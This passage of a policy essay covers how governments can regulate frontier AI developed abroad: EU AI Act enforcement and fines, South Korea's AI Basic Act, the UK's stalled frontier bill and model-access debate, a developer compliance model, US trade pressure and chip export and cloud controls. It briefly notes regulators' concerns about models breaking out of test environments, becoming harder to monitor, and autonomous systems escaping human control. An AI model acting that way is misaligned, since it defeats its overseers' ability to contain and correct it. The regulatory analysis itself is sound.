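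The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such companies in the EU. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not tell Euractiv which companies they were, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer has had to answer.

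Some of the AI Office's questions concern what happens before release, such as whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In November it asked both companies for more (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

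In September a Commission spokesman reminded developers that it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), says the Commission had not publicly raised these powers in connection with particular incidents before. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. So far it has obtained documents and made threats, but it has not fined anyone under these rules or taken a model off the market.

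That is still more than most countries could get. American companies have had to answer a foreign regulator's questions about accidents on their own test machines, though their answers may not be accurate. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

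Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and that it can demand access to the model and its source code. The detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The evaluations should give the AI Office good evidence of what a finished model can do, but they are much less useful for establishing how a company trained it.

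### Fines, recalls and the Digital Omnibus

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, Wilson Sonsini reports. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion:

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the Commission can fine a company at most €15 million. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing to answer the Commission's questions or to give it access to a model is also an offence.

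A large fine gives a company with European customers a good reason to cooperate. If the company hosts the model, it can comply with a withdrawal order by cutting off users in the EU, but a recall would do little about weights that have already been published.

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products to August 2028. It did not change the duties of general-purpose model providers, the 10^25 presumption, the Commission's powers over models or the fines for breaking these rules. But it removed the Commission's power to make the Code of Practice generally valid across the EU by a formal legal act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

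The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Officials may inspect premises, copy records and seal rooms. To make a company cooperate, they may impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the company with €50 billion:

€50 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €6.8 million a day

But they may only enter premises "located in the Union". A developer with no European office gives them nothing to inspect.

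### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 4 applies it to acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea, which writes the effects doctrine into statute. This makes it broader than the EU's law on this point. If a model being tested in California broke into a company in Seoul, the Korean government would not have to argue about whether anyone had placed the model on the market.

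The safety duties are similar to the European ones but less extensive. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. But these duties apply only to systems that meet the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the law's two other conditions, and in January the government thought no system met all three.

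The duty to appoint a domestic representative covers more companies because it depends on the company's size. It applies to a foreign AI company without a Korean office if it has total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the company as having broken them.

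The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion takes in about every ten seconds. Companies can be fined for failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users in advance that a service uses AI, or ignoring an order to correct a violation. A developer that neglects its risk assessment would therefore be fined only if it ignored an order to correct the problem. The law has a grace period of at least a year, so few companies can expect a fine before late January 2027.

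| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct abroad that it covers | Placing a model on the EU market | Any act that affects the Korean market or users |
| Notice of a large run | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to | None |
| Local representative | Every foreign provider, except for some open-source models | Foreign companies above a certain revenue or number of users |
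| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won |
| Can the government stop a run abroad? | No | No |

A large fine matters more here than a broad claim of jurisdiction. South Korea claims wider jurisdiction than the EU, but so far it has gained little beyond a local contact for the biggest companies, and its fine is small enough that a developer could treat it as a fee. The EU can expect developers with substantial European revenue to provide real documentation, safety plans and incident reports. It can also demand changes to a model on its market, which may lead the developer to train the next one differently.

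Neither the EU nor South Korea can delay the run in Texas. If the company decides halfway through that it will not offer the model in either market, it can finish training and use the model at home. The EU would have at most a notice that the run had taken place, and South Korea would have no notice.

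## Would a country that legislates alone lose access to the best models?

Few developers would give up the EU's market of 450 million people, so the EU can demand a lot from them. Britain's market is much smaller, at about 69 million. Its government has promised since 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but hasn't yet done so, and ministers now argue that a law might lead American companies to withhold those models from Britain. Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives the government some leverage over the company, but its owner is American. Most other countries that import models have less bargaining power, so if Britain can't set terms for foreign developers, they probably can't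 either.

### The promised bill

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues had this expected bill in mind when they wrote their advice on how to cover foreign developers. Ministers delayed the bill in early 2025, reportedly to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and delayed it again that summer in favour of a broader bill. By September 2026 they had introduced neither bill, according to *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026).

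In the meantime Britain has relied on its AI Security Institute (AISI). The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it has more than 100 technical specialists. Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models, in some cases before release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate because it keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress while calls for regulation grow louder.

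Many of those calls came from Parliament. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI law and an oversight body with authority over the whole AI supply chain. More than 70 MPs and peers also urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Ministers did not seem to have settled on an alternative. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

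### The October amendment

The government then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on October 12 that ministers would explore using the bill against AI risks, including the risk that an autonomous system escapes human control. Ministers also wanted a way to identify and report near misses.

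A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. But Smith, who opposes the amendment, reads it as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. She says it would let the government inspect developers, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused.

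The bill would apply to foreign developers through their customers. Suppose a British electricity company uses an American model to manage faults on its network. British law already regulates the electricity company, and the government could treat the model's developer as one of its critical suppliers, even though the developer's computers are in Texas. Smith thinks the developer of an open-weight model could be treated this way too. EU law is less strict, since it lets such a developer exclude the EU.

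The British government would still have trouble inspecting anything in Texas. In practice, its power would be over the electricity company, which it could presumably tell to change supplier. That would matter to a developer with many customers in essential services, but not to one that had published its weights and sold nothing in Britain. The power would also depend on a British essential service using the model, so the government would have no say over a training run whose product nobody in Britain had yet used.

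Smith also objects to the procedure, because the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament roughly one day to examine it. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an act, would follow after consultation with industry. The amendment's reach would depend on those rules, which ministers had not yet written, so both descriptions of it could be right.

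### What the Commons committee asked for

In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs that they had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions about that evidence. The committee published the first report from this inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on November 18.

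The committee praises AISI but stresses that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about an accident, or prevail when it disagrees with the company about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's rules and makes recommendations on each. Seven concern what a developer does before or at release, though some of these would be harder to close than others when the developer is abroad.

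| Gap the committee identifies | What Britain could do about a foreign developer |
|---|---|
| No legal power to get access to models | Make access a condition of sale |
| No independent check on safety claims | Require an auditor's report before sale |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Ask for evidence about models on sale, but not inspect or stop a run |
| No safety evidence required before release | Make it a condition of sale |
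| No mandatory incident reports | Require them from companies that sell in Britain |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Block a model in Britain, but not elsewhere |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Very little once someone abroad has published the weights |

The "power to stop" in the committee's report covers deployment. It could take a model away from British users but would not stop a training run in Texas. The committee notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", so it doesn't rely on one law. It suggests combining rules for known risks with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and a global convention on AI safety.

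### Reynolds and Byrne

Burnham seemed to move towards the committee's position on November 30, when MPs questioned him about AI. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the developers' offices. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, Burnham said he had spoken directly to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some of them thought governments needed to intervene.

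He did not promise to make any of this law, and six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against doing so. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds told the BBC it would be counterproductive to take a legal step and lose access to frontier models. He opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, and likened proposing rules with no one to regulate to having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. He also said that no single country could legislate for the best models, because they appear first in the United States and some time later in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

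Byrne replied, correctly, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as the EU and South Korea already do in their own territories. He and Reynolds were largely talking about different laws, and Reynolds is also right that a British statute could not slow a training run in Texas.

Reynolds's remaining, practical point is that developers might prefer to sell elsewhere. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments that need to assess a model, for outside evaluators, and for security researchers who use models to defend computer systems. A developer could treat each of these groups, and ordinary customers, differently.

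Constantin notes that British officials also fear AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. This would be a real loss, because AISI's tests tell the government what new models can do. AISI recently found, for example, that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, which is useful to know as early as possible. A developer that wanted to keep its British customers could still stop showing AISI its unreleased models, since AISI pays nothing for them. Parliament could respond by making early access a condition of sale, but a law can't easily make the company's engineers helpful, and they know best how to remove a model's safeguards for a test.

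Access may depend as much on the US government as on the developers. The Cabinet Office reported in October that AISI had begun evaluating the newest models after working with the leading developers and the US government. If American officials disliked a British law, they might discourage the companies from cooperating, even if the companies didn't mind the law.

### How often developers have held models back

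The best evidence on customers' access comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by GovAI, an organisation that researches AI governance. The study covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each late or missing release.

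Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. These are about 41 and 26 releases, which add up to nearly all of the 68 cases in the dataset, so the researchers apparently counted a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Another nine seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

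Data protection law was the chief obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more trouble than those that handle only text. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to the EU enforcing its law more strictly and being slow to explain how it applies to language models. A developer can plan for a strict rule if it knows what the rule requires, but an unclear rule may lead it to wait even if the regulator would have approved the model.

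In an early example, Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but EU users had to wait until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had raised concerns.

GovAI found that Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on a widely used index of capabilities. The EU waited once, when Anthropic launched the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late, although European software developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the start. Smith cites GovAI's 7% as proof that regulation is already delaying British access to frontier models, but most releases are not of the best model in the world. Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies held back no public release from either market, though they gave some specialised models only to selected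 organisations.

A delay of that length could still be costly. Drawing on OECD estimates, the Commons committee calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion to Britain's annual output with each year that passes. If all of this growth depended on the newest models, and each one reached Britain 71 days late, the economy would always be 71 days behind where it might have been:

£38 billion × 71 ÷ 365 ≈ £7.4 billion a year

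The actual loss would be well below this, because companies would keep using the previous models in the meantime and often take months to adopt a new one anyway.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model, but this is only limited reassurance. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the eight-year dataset, and the Commission could not enforce them until after the dataset ended. Britain had no frontier AI law. The study therefore shows how four American companies reacted to privacy law, not how they would react to a duty to submit models for testing. It also leaves out Chinese developers, who may care less about British or European customers.

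Italy came closer to acting alone. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, which has about 59 million people, somewhat fewer than Britain. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. These changes cost OpenAI little, though, and it had reason to expect that other European regulators would want them too.

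Threats to leave are weaker evidence than departures. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. But some companies do carry out such threats. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta, whose business relied much less on news than Google's did, removed it from Facebook and Instagram there.

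### When a developer complies, delays or leaves

These cases suggest that a developer compares what a market is worth with what the rules would cost. Suppose that it has finished a model that it expects to sell for a year before a better one replaces it. It would make a profit P in the country over that year if there were no rules. It can pay S to meet the rules by the day of the worldwide launch, or it can launch late in that country and pay a smaller amount, D, because it no longer has to hurry. If t is the delay as a fraction of the year, its choices are worth:

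Comply at launch: P − S

Delay: P × (1 − t) − D

Leave: 0

The developer picks the highest of the three. All the numbers below are hypothetical. The EU's economy is about five times as large as Britain's, so P is $400 million in Britain and $2 billion in the EU. A delay lasts 60 days, which makes t about 0.16. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | S | D | Britain: comply at launch | Britain: delay | Developer's choice in Britain | EU: comply at launch | EU: delay | Developer's choice in the EU |
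|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and an audit | 20 | 10 | 380 | 324 | Comply at launch | 1,980 | 1,661 | Comply at launch |
| Pass independent tests before sale | 120 | 20 | 280 | 314 | Delay | 1,880 | 1,651 | Comply at launch |
| Rebuild the training process to a national standard | 700 | 500 | −300 | −166 | Leave | 1,300 | 1,171 | Comply at launch |
| Never train above a fixed size anywhere | 5,000 | 5,000 | −4,600 | −4,666 | Leave | −3,000 | −3,329 | Leave |

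The developer accepts the safety plan and the audit in both Britain and the EU. Finishing independent tests in time for launch would cost it an extra $100 million. Sixty days without sales would cost it $66 million in Britain and $329 million in the EU, so it delays the British launch but spends the extra $100 million to launch on time in the EU. It would change its training process for the EU but not for Britain, and neither market is large enough to make it stop training big models.

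In GovAI's data, the EU had more delays despite being the larger market, whereas the table shows the opposite pattern for independent tests. This fits the model only if meeting the rules in time cost more in the EU, as GovAI's account of tougher enforcement and slower guidance suggests.

In the model, it also matters whether a country really legislates alone. Suppose the developer has already rebuilt its training process for the EU, and Britain accepts the same standard. Proving compliance to Britain might then cost $20 million instead of $700 million, so the developer would comply at launch and keep $380 million. A small country that copies a larger one's rule can impose a duty that it could not have imposed alone, but it gives up the chance to write a better one.

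A real developer would also consider later years and other markets. It might leave Britain over a rule that costs little to follow if it expected its exit to deter a dozen other countries from passing similar rules. But competition would discourage it from leaving. If Anthropic left and OpenAI stayed, British companies would build their systems on OpenAI's models, and Anthropic would struggle to win them back. Britain would lose access to all the leading models only if every leading developer left. As long as one stayed, the loss would be the difference in quality between its model and the best one, which has often been small.

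The model also assumes that Britain can keep noncompliant developers out of its market. If it can't, a developer can also sell there without complying and risk a fine.

### When a large market's rules spread

A developer that meets one market's rules sometimes decides to follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the home of the EU's main institutions. She argues that it requires five conditions. The market must be large, and its government must be both willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must cover something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers rather than investment. And the developer must find it cheaper, or technically or legally simpler, to follow one standard worldwide than to run a separate version for each market.

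Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. They described two ways a rule can spread. Companies may apply it worldwide for convenience, or other governments may copy it into law. They thought both were likely for at least parts of the EU's rules, and that companies would be more inclined to keep a single version when the rule affected an early stage of development. A developer can easily show only Europeans a notice that they are talking to a machine, but it would have to train a second model to limit a change in the training data to Europe.

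Once a developer accepts a rule on training, its models should therefore follow that rule everywhere, because nobody wants to pay for two frontier training runs, one for Europe and one for everyone else. This also gives the developer more to lose by accepting. If a European rule made the model slightly worse or delayed it by three months, the company would have to offer the worse or later model in every market, or else ignore the rule and withhold the model from Europe. Blocking users in one region is easy for a company that runs its model on its own servers. In 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama models that could interpret images but withheld them from the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

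Britain meets some of Bradford's conditions. It has experienced regulators and, in AISI, more technical knowledge of frontier models than most governments. Its consumers can't move any more easily than Europe's. But its market is much smaller, and its government does not yet want strict rules. A British law that imposed a new requirement would probably have little effect on how American companies train their models. It might still influence other governments if it worked, as AISI has done without legal powers.

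A country can get documents and test results from developers more easily than it can get them to change how they train models. A company that has prepared a safety framework for the EU can send the British government a copy with almost no extra work, though it may hesitate if it fears that the government will leak the document or use it in court. A country that asks for what developers already give the EU therefore has a good chance of getting it, even if its market is much smaller than Britain's.

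### Pressure from Washington

The US government, like developers, can punish a country for its rules. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets it impose tariffs on a country whose policies it judges unreasonable and a burden on American commerce. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies in ways he thought unfair. He named several digital services taxes, including Britain's 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users.

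In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, and the Canadian government dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules. In December, after the EU had fined X €120 million, the US trade representative's office named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including Mistral, the French AI developer. The United States also suspended a technology agreement with Britain that month, reportedly in frustration over Britain's digital tax and food standards, among other things.

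The compliance model leaves out this kind of pressure, because the cost falls on other industries in the country that made the rule. Britain exports roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States. An extra 10% tariff on those goods would come to £6 billion a year if trade stayed the same, though American importers would pay part of it and some trade would disappear. That is many times what a developer in the example stood to earn in Britain. A government could therefore decide that the law was too expensive even if it was confident that every developer would accept its terms.

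Trump's threats have not always worked. Britain kept its digital tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, and the EU left the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models in place when it amended the law in 2026. Most of the cases so far concern taxes and fines, which cost American companies much more than a duty to hand over safety documents.

The United States can also cut off access directly, whatever the importing country does. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does. Reynolds assumes that a country that passes no law will keep its access, but those withdrawals were not caused by a British or European AI law.

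A country that legislates anyway can make American retaliation harder to justify by following California's law closely. A duty for models above 10^26 FLOP will fall mostly on American companies, however neutral its wording, because they carry out most of the training runs of that size. If the duty closely matches California's, the companies already have the documents, and American officials would have to explain why it is unfair for Britain to require them too. The White House might still object, since it also opposes many of the state laws.

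## Can controls on chips and cloud computing limit training abroad?

A condition on sales has little effect on a developer that sells nothing in the country. But every developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, so a government that controls the supply of chips has leverage even over a developer it has no other dealings with. The United States has restricted Chinese companies' purchases of AI chips since 2022, and in November 2026 it began to restrict their use of them in foreign data centres. No other government has tried as hard to limit how much training happens in another country. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target of the US controls is advanced AI, and that semiconductors are the means of reaching it.

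### Who makes the chips and the machines

Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, and TSMC, their main manufacturer, depend on suppliers that are just as hard to replace. A finished chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply the data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. TSMC prints the finest patterns on logic dies with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Other steps need equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California, or from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Most chip-design software is American.

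China can't easily replace any of these suppliers. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to processes of about the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's, so a chip of the same size has less computing power.

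### American law and foreign factories

Export law traditionally covers goods that leave a country. On its own, that would give the United States little control over a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to a buyer in Asia. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product.

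Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. No American company is a party to the contract, and the chip never enters the United States. But if the chip is powerful enough to be on the American control list, the factory needs a licence from the US Commerce Department before it can deliver, because it etches the chip with machines from California.

The factory has good reasons to comply, because it needs spare parts, software updates and new machines from American suppliers, and the US government could cut these off. When the government applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying it within months. Compliance has not been perfect since then. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025.

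Allies have not always accepted American export rules that apply to their companies. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and the administration gave up within five months. The chip controls have lasted longer, partly because the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own restrictions on chipmaking machines in 2023.

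### The American rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It has changed them often, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | What BIS did | Who or what it affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for powerful AI chips and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Exports to China |
| October 2023 | Covered more chips and countries, and added a test of where the buyer is based | 22 countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau, and their companies anywhere |
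| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Almost every country, until BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 |
| January 2026 | Began to consider some chip sales to China case by case | Chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that the 2023 test still applied | Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Data centres worldwide |

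Nvidia could still sell some chips to China legally after the 2022 rule. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, with slower connections. After BIS restricted the H800 in 2023, Nvidia designed the much slower H20. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips, mostly these two models, went to China legally in 2024. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own Ascend 910B chips that year. The US government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports of it.

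Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the 2023 headquarters test as a worldwide licence requirement for sales to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. If a Chinese developer orders chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, the seller needs a licence, just as it would for a delivery to Shanghai.

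The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, was the closest thing yet to a global licensing system for training capacity. It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced quantity limits, and arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused. The rule also covered the weights of some models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to give large clusters to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

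That announcement caused confusion about whether the headquarters test still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had restated parts of earlier rules. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that the test still applied, and Crowell & Moring advised clients in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that the 2023 requirement was still fully in force.

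### Selling H200s to China

Meanwhile, the government had loosened its policy on sales to China itself. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for any chip on the control list. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case decision for chips below two limits, one on memory bandwidth and one on "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so for both chips:

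1,000 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 16,000 TPP

The limit is 21,000. Nvidia's newer B300 does 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 54,000 (13,500 × 4), so it is still subject to the presumption of refusal.

The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American customers' orders, and it may ship at most half as much of a product to China as it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. The buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

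The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips*, a forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the cap at about 900,000 H200 equivalents and calculated that sales of 700,000 to 900,000 would roughly triple the compute that Chinese companies could otherwise add in a year. It assumed that Huawei would make chips worth 390,000 H200s in 2026. Epoch AI has since estimated more than twice that, in which case the sales would only double the total. These estimates are based on the sales the rule allows, and in April 2026 Epoch AI considered the rule's effect on legal shipments uncertain.

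### Renting chips in a third country

None of these rules stopped a Chinese developer from renting chips that another company owned outside China. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to such rentals, in a rule that took effect on November 19. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

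The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later starts renting them to such customers on that scale. Data centres that had Chinese customers before the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

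"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or across several that operate as one:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 per chip = 750 chips of the H100's speed

750 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

10^26 FLOP ÷ (3 × 10^17 FLOP/s) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

The rule therefore covers customers who rent less than a hundredth of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. Even a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 750 chips about a year. The rule does not distinguish between training a model and running one for users, so it also covers a Chinese company that rents a thousand chips to answer customers' questions.

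BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it thinks buyers there might pass them on. American-owned users in those countries are mostly exempt. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept a provision that applies the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so some of this may change. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over what the rule says about earlier deals, because BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether they were legal.

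### Asking cloud companies about their customers

A cloud company can see when a customer uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks and can cut the customer off at once, but nobody can recall an exported chip. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim used this contrast to argue for a know-your-customer scheme under which cloud companies would also report risky customers to the US government. They thought it would be more precise than a ban on chips, which also affects harmless buyers.

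The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. Its rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who were training a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted or banned certain accounts. If a company in Jakarta had rented 20,000 chips from Microsoft to train such a model, Microsoft would have had to report it to the department.

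The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks were based on an order from Trump's first term, but they also remained a proposal. The Diffusion Rule was less demanding for cloud companies. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that in some cases they were expected to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it was training, and to apply for a licence if necessary. That expectation lapsed with the rest of the rule.

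*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the United States still needs a know-your-customer scheme to enforce its existing controls and find out how companies get around them.

The 2026 rules indirectly introduced part of such a scheme. To avoid breaking the November rule, an operator has to find out where its larger customers' parent companies are based, but it doesn't have to ask what they are training, how large the run is, or what tests they plan. The rule produces a record of Chinese customers rather than the record of large foreign runs on American clouds that the 2024 proposal would have produced.

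A host country could impose the missing reporting duty itself. Malaysia, for example, could require every data centre on its territory to report training runs above a certain size, regardless of who owned the building or where the customer came from. Because Malaysia would be regulating conduct at home, it would avoid the legal problems that a Chilean rule on training in Texas would face. But the reports would go to the Malaysian government, not to importing countries.

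### How large is the compute gap?

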